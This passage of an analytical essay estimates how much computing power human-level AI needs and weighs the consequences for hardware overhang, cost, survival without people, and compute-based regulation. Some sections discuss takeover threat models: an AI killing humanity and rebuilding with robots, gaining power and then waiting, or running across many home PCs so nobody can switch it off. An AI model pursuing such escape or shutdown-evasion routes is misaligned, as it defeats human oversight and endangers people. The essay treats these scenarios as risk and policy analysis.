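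Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why they doubted the second step. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

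What happens when human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software held it back. If hardware was the limit, the first AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the number of AIs can grow only as fast as people build chips. If software was the limit, chips will have kept improving while researchers searched for the algorithm. Once they find it, people can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early, but abruptly if it came late.

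The size of today's overhang is easy to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of those were running. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the running chips could do 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s. Dividing by the low and high requirements gives:

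- 1.6 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 160 million copies
- 1.6 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 160,000 copies

The next table adds some other estimates, counting 80 GB of memory for each H100.

| What one human-level AI needs | Copies the chips could run |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes's upper bound) | 160 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure) | 16 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Metaculus median, rounded) | 160,000 |
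| 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (top of the middle half on Metaculus) | about 500 |
| 100 GB of memory | 13 million |
| 100 TB of memory | 13,000 |

The memory rows are based on the assumption that every copy needs its own store of knowledge. Copies with identical, fixed parameters could share one store, as a chatbot's many users share one model. But Byrnes thinks a human-level AI must keep learning as it works, and copies that learn different things would soon need separate stores.

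At the low requirement, the chips could run about as many AIs as there are people with jobs in the United States. Even at the high requirement, they could run 160,000, though copies of one AI would duplicate much of each other's work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it has tripled again in 2026, the current numbers are about three times those in the table.

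Some people conclude that it would be safer to develop human-level AI soon, before the overhang grows. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023. Byrnes replies that it has long been too late for that. If he is right about the hardware, his reply holds, because a year's delay would raise the number of possible copies from 160 million to 480 million, and 160 million is already enough to transform the world. Altman's argument is stronger if the hardware requirement is near the top of the Metaculus range, because a year's delay would then raise the number from 500 to 1,500, and governments might find 500 copies much easier to deal with.

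The existing chips also have owners and are already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Even the developer of the first human-level AI would have to buy or rent most of the hardware in these calculations, which would take time. But the chips' owners would have a strong reason to agree if running a copy of the AI earned more than the chips' current use.

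An overhang could also appear after the first human-level AI, if AIs then make their own algorithms more efficient. Even if hardware held back the first AI, it could then be plentiful for its successors. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives an example that starts with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After six years' worth of progress at the recent rate, there might be 30 million much more capable AIs thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

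### Could the cost rule it out?

Some sceptics think human-level AI will never matter much because it would take an impossible amount of computing power and electricity. Byrnes points out that in early 2023 anyone could rent eight linked A100s, Nvidia's previous data-centre GPUs, for less than $10 an hour. Together they perform about 25 times as many operations per second as his upper bound for human-level AI, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. So even if he has underestimated the requirement tenfold and hardware never improves again, people could run any number of AIs as capable as John von Neumann for $10 an hour each.

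Electricity is cheaper still. A computer that used 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost $2 an hour to power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The sceptics' argument fails even if the high compute requirement is right. An AI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would occupy about 100 H100s. If each rents for $3 an hour, the AI would cost $300 an hour, including about $7 for electricity. That is too much for most office work but similar to what some lawyers charge. At the 75th percentile of the Metaculus forecasts, one AI would need 31,000 H100s and cost more than $90,000 an hour. A developer might still pay that for a while if the AI could find ways to make itself cheaper to run.

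Metaculus also forecasts the cost of running the first emulation of a human brain. The median is $7,620 per hour of the emulated person's experience, with a range from $138 to $381,000. But the forecasters give emulation only a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level AI, and copying a brain in detail is probably one of the most expensive ways to get the same abilities. Cost could delay widespread use of human-level AI, but would rule it out only if nearly every estimate is far too low.

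### Could an AI keep itself running without people?

In many accounts of catastrophe, an AI wipes out humanity because people stand in the way of its goals. A common objection is that the AI would be killing itself too, since nobody would be left to run the power stations and chip factories. Byrnes answers by imagining an Earth with no people, one AI server, one solar cell and one robot body that the AI controls remotely. The robot builds a crude second robot from old car parts. The two robots build more, and the number keeps doubling.

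Byrnes notes that the story doesn't work if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs. Suppose the power comes from solar panels that each produce 400 watts in full sun and a fifth of that on average. A gaming PC drawing 600 watts would need about eight panels, plus batteries for the night. A hundred H100s, at 700 watts each, would need nearly 900 panels, and ten thousand would need almost 90,000 to control one robot. An AI could reduce these numbers per robot by leaving routine movements to a simpler program and making only the difficult decisions itself, which would let it control several robots at once.

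Robots could put up eight panels, or perhaps 900, but they would also have to replace worn-out chips, which can't be made from car parts. Making chips takes extremely pure materials and some of the most complicated machines in the world, each of which depends on many other factories. Byrnes leaves open how small a working chip industry could be. In *Foom & Doom 1* he relies more on existing chips, and expects there will already be enough for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. That matches the 160 million in the table. If he is right that a human-level AI needs little computing power, that many AIs would have years to rebuild a chip industry before their hardware failed. The task looks much harder with 160,000 AIs, or 500.

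Discussions of advanced AI often neglect this physical side. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes predictions that AI will soon build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy, for this reason. The same criticism applies equally to predictions of robots on an empty Earth. If human-level AI runs on very little hardware, computing power is no longer an obstacle, but the need for factories still is.

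Not all accounts of catastrophe need an AI that can survive alone from the start. An AI could gain power first, then wait a few decades while people build more chips and robots. In that case, the hardware requirement matters much less. Another objection is that an AI would keep people alive as workers because the brain is so efficient. Byrnes rejects this too, and it makes sense only if chips remain a far more expensive way to do the same thinking.

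### Would larger AIs protect people from smaller ones?

If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can presumably run something much more intelligent. One could argue that only the balance of power matters, so that careless people with gaming PCs are no great danger as long as responsible organisations have stronger AIs.

Byrnes accepts that larger AIs will be stronger but doubts that their owners will use them to protect everyone else. He compares the situation with gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. Many clever people and powerful governments have not banned it. Most are not trying to, and a few fund it. Defence may also be harder than attack. An AI's ability to start a pandemic depends on its own capability, and a more capable AI elsewhere doesn't reduce it.

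*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) clarifies both sides of this dispute by distinguishing two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given ability becomes cheaper, so more people can have it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

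The leading developers' advantage matters more for some tasks than for others. In automated trading, a slightly faster program can win most of the profit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger model now gains almost nothing. If some dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, small developers will eventually match the leaders at it, though the leaders could still run far more copies.

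Pilz and colleagues expect strong models to be useful for defence in areas such as computer security, where they could detect attacks by weaker ones. Biology may be different, because even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model had helped to design. Byrnes's main example is a pandemic, which falls within biology, where having a stronger model helps least. His reply is therefore convincing for that danger, but less so for dangers that a stronger AI could stop as they happen.

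Smaller developers can also stay close behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways: invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or use their models, for instance to generate training data. The second and third depend on the leaders' work, so they can bring a small developer close to the frontier but not past it. Only the first fits Byrnes's scenario, in which an unknown group suddenly has the most capable AI in the world.

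Another objection to the whole question is that only the first human-level AIs matter, and they will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest cluster available. By the time one fits on a home PC, the argument goes, humanity will either be dead or have well-behaved AIs to advise it. But Byrnes thinks a small group could find the method first and work with whatever hardware it has, and that the prospect of helpful AIs is no excuse for failing to plan.

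In *Foom & Doom 1* he adds a reason to expect little warning. He guesses that once the new type of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. His guess rests mostly on his belief that the brain's learning method is fairly simple, which nobody can test until someone finds the method.

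If Byrnes is wrong about this and the first human-level AI needs a huge cluster, there will be an interval before a home PC can run it. Pilz and colleagues think the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people is critical, because governments can use it to prepare defences. Going by the rates at which language models have been shrinking, an AI that first needs 1 TB of memory might fit on a gaming graphics card after one and a half to four years. The interval would be shorter if the developer published the model's parameters or failed to keep them secret, because other people could start compressing the model immediately.

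### An AI scattered over ordinary computers

In some accounts, an uncontrolled AI survives by running on so many ordinary computers that nobody can switch it off. Whether this could happen depends mainly on how much computing power one copy needs.

At the low requirement, a single gaming PC can hold a complete AI. Switching off one machine would stop only the copy on it. The copies wouldn't need any connection to keep running.

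At the high requirement, one AI would need about 300 gaming cards even if they all worked at full speed. If the cards were in 300 different homes and each passed its results to the next, the delays alone would add about 12 seconds to every token. The AI would also stop whenever a machine holding the only copy of one of its parts went offline. To think at human speed, it would have to run in data centres, where operators know who their customers are and can cut off the power.

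The hardware requirement could also fall between a home PC and a giant cluster. An AI that needed a few hundred gigabytes of memory wouldn't fit on a home PC, but it would fit on a single server with eight data-centre GPUs. Thousands of companies and universities own such servers, and anyone can rent one. An AI that could do professional work would earn more than the $10 an hour that Byrnes quotes for the rent. An AI that ran on one of these servers would be harder to control than one that needed a giant cluster, but the servers have identifiable owners, and most are in buildings that governments could inspect.

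Home computers supply much less total computing power than data centres do. The 130,000 RTX 4090 sales that Byrnes had seen reported would amount to less than 1% of the 16 million H100s, even if each card were as fast as an H100. That figure covers only the card's first few months on sale, so there must be many more by now. But a gaming card is only about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so even 10 million of them would equal about a fifth of the data-centre total. (These cards would come on top of that total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a count of specialised AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.)

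An uncontrolled AI also couldn't use all of that, because people use their own computers and switch them off. An RTX 5090 running at full power all month uses about 410 kilowatt-hours, which costs $41 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and many owners would notice the bill, the noise or the slow games. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that an AI has to divide its resources between research and other work, and that AIs running on stolen computers are unlikely to be able to spend more than 10% of their capacity on basic research. The 10% is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because an AI that has to keep replacing its computers has less capacity left to improve itself than one in a well-supplied laboratory.

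A scattered AI would therefore probably fall behind the AIs in large data centres. It could still cause a catastrophe if it had reached the absolute level of ability that Byrnes worries about, since a few copies would then be enough to cause one. The AIs that people can run at home in late 2026 are well below that level. They are about a year behind the best models and can't yet do a professional's job unsupervised.

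The catastrophe scenario depends much more on the claim that a human-level AI can run on a home PC than on the claim that one AI can divide itself among many machines. An AI that fits on one PC doesn't need to divide itself, and one that doesn't fit becomes slow and fragile when divided among home PCs.

### Rules based on computing power

Governments can regulate AI through its hardware by setting a threshold for the computation used in training, limiting how many chips anyone may connect without permission, or tracking who owns the chips and what they run on them.

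The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it gives the developers of such models extra duties. Supporters of a treaty to restrict advanced AI have proposed limits on the size of chip clusters, with inspections to enforce them.

Defenders of such rules can point out that a few companies own most of the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Pilz and colleagues argue that monitoring the largest clusters reveals the largest training runs, which are likely to produce the most capable models. Hardware also limits how many copies of a model a developer can run, so a government that controlled it could act quickly against a dangerous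 model in wide use.

A fixed threshold on training computation becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues say that GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, developers could match GPT-4 three years later with about 5 × 10²² FLOP, far below a threshold of 10²⁵. The threshold would still identify newer and stronger models at the frontier, but it wouldn't permanently restrict any particular ability.

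Restricting hardware also slows some kinds of progress more than others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements to language models on small training runs. Together, the improvements that help at any scale had the same effect as using up to 3.5 times as much computation. Improvements designed for large-scale training made the smallest models worse and only broke even as the models grew. So people without large clusters could still make progress but would miss some of the most important inventions, or fail to recognise them.

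Small models can already cause some kinds of harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.8 27B, and found that the harmful campaigns it studied took relatively little computing power. These harms fall well short of human extinction, but rules designed for the largest models can miss them, and so can a rule that covers every large cluster.

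The treaty approach depends heavily on how much hardware an AI needs. If a treaty limited each unregistered cluster to 16 H100s, a cluster could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It would need 20 years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody could secretly train a model that needs that much computation on one cluster. But if an AI could learn as a person does, from about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the same 16 chips could train it in six or seven weeks.

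| What human-level AI needs | A threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOP | A limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run | misses it by a factor of about 160 | allows people to train it, and to run about 160 copies per cluster |
| more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run | covers the developer, but not people who run a leaked copy | prevents secret training, but not running |
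| more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run | covers the developer | prevents secret training, and slows each copy to about a sixth of human speed |

People could try to avoid a cluster limit by training one model on many small clusters over the internet. Training a large model this way has so far taken powerful machines. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200s, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. A limit equivalent to 16 H100s would therefore have covered every participant, but a limit of a few hundred would have missed them all. In the Pluralis-8B run, more than half of the machines had gaming cards, and most contributors would have stayed below either limit, but the model was much smaller.

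*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that nobody knows where a safe limit lies. Engineers can handle uranium safely because they can calculate what amount and arrangement will start a chain reaction, but no similar theory shows which combinations of memory, speed and time are enough for a dangerous AI. A Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe, and the essay considers the ten largest supercomputers almost certainly dangerous. Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters differ by a factor of a thousand on where the limit lies between those two.

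Byrnes is the most thorough critic of hardware-based regulation. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that once people know the new method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it is probably better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what they run, but only slightly. He most fears research on small models whose designers publish their results, and he considers regulating it hopeless. He also worries that campaigns against large language models will win sympathy for the researchers trying to replace them with something more powerful.

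His criticism is strong only if human-level AI takes little computation both to train and to run. If it takes little to run but a great deal to train, governments could still find out who was about to create it by monitoring large clusters. The developer would then have to keep the parameters secret, since regulators could not find the copies if they leaked. Byrnes expects the parameters to leak sooner or later, so he thinks monitoring would only delay their spread. Defenders of hardware rules can accept that and still think the delay is worthwhile.

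Pilz and colleagues accept that hardware controls may be inadequate if an individual can do great harm with a widely available model. They suggest also controlling the other things an attacker needs, for example by restricting laboratory equipment and having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Those measures would work equally well whether the attacker's AI ran in a data centre or on a gaming PC.
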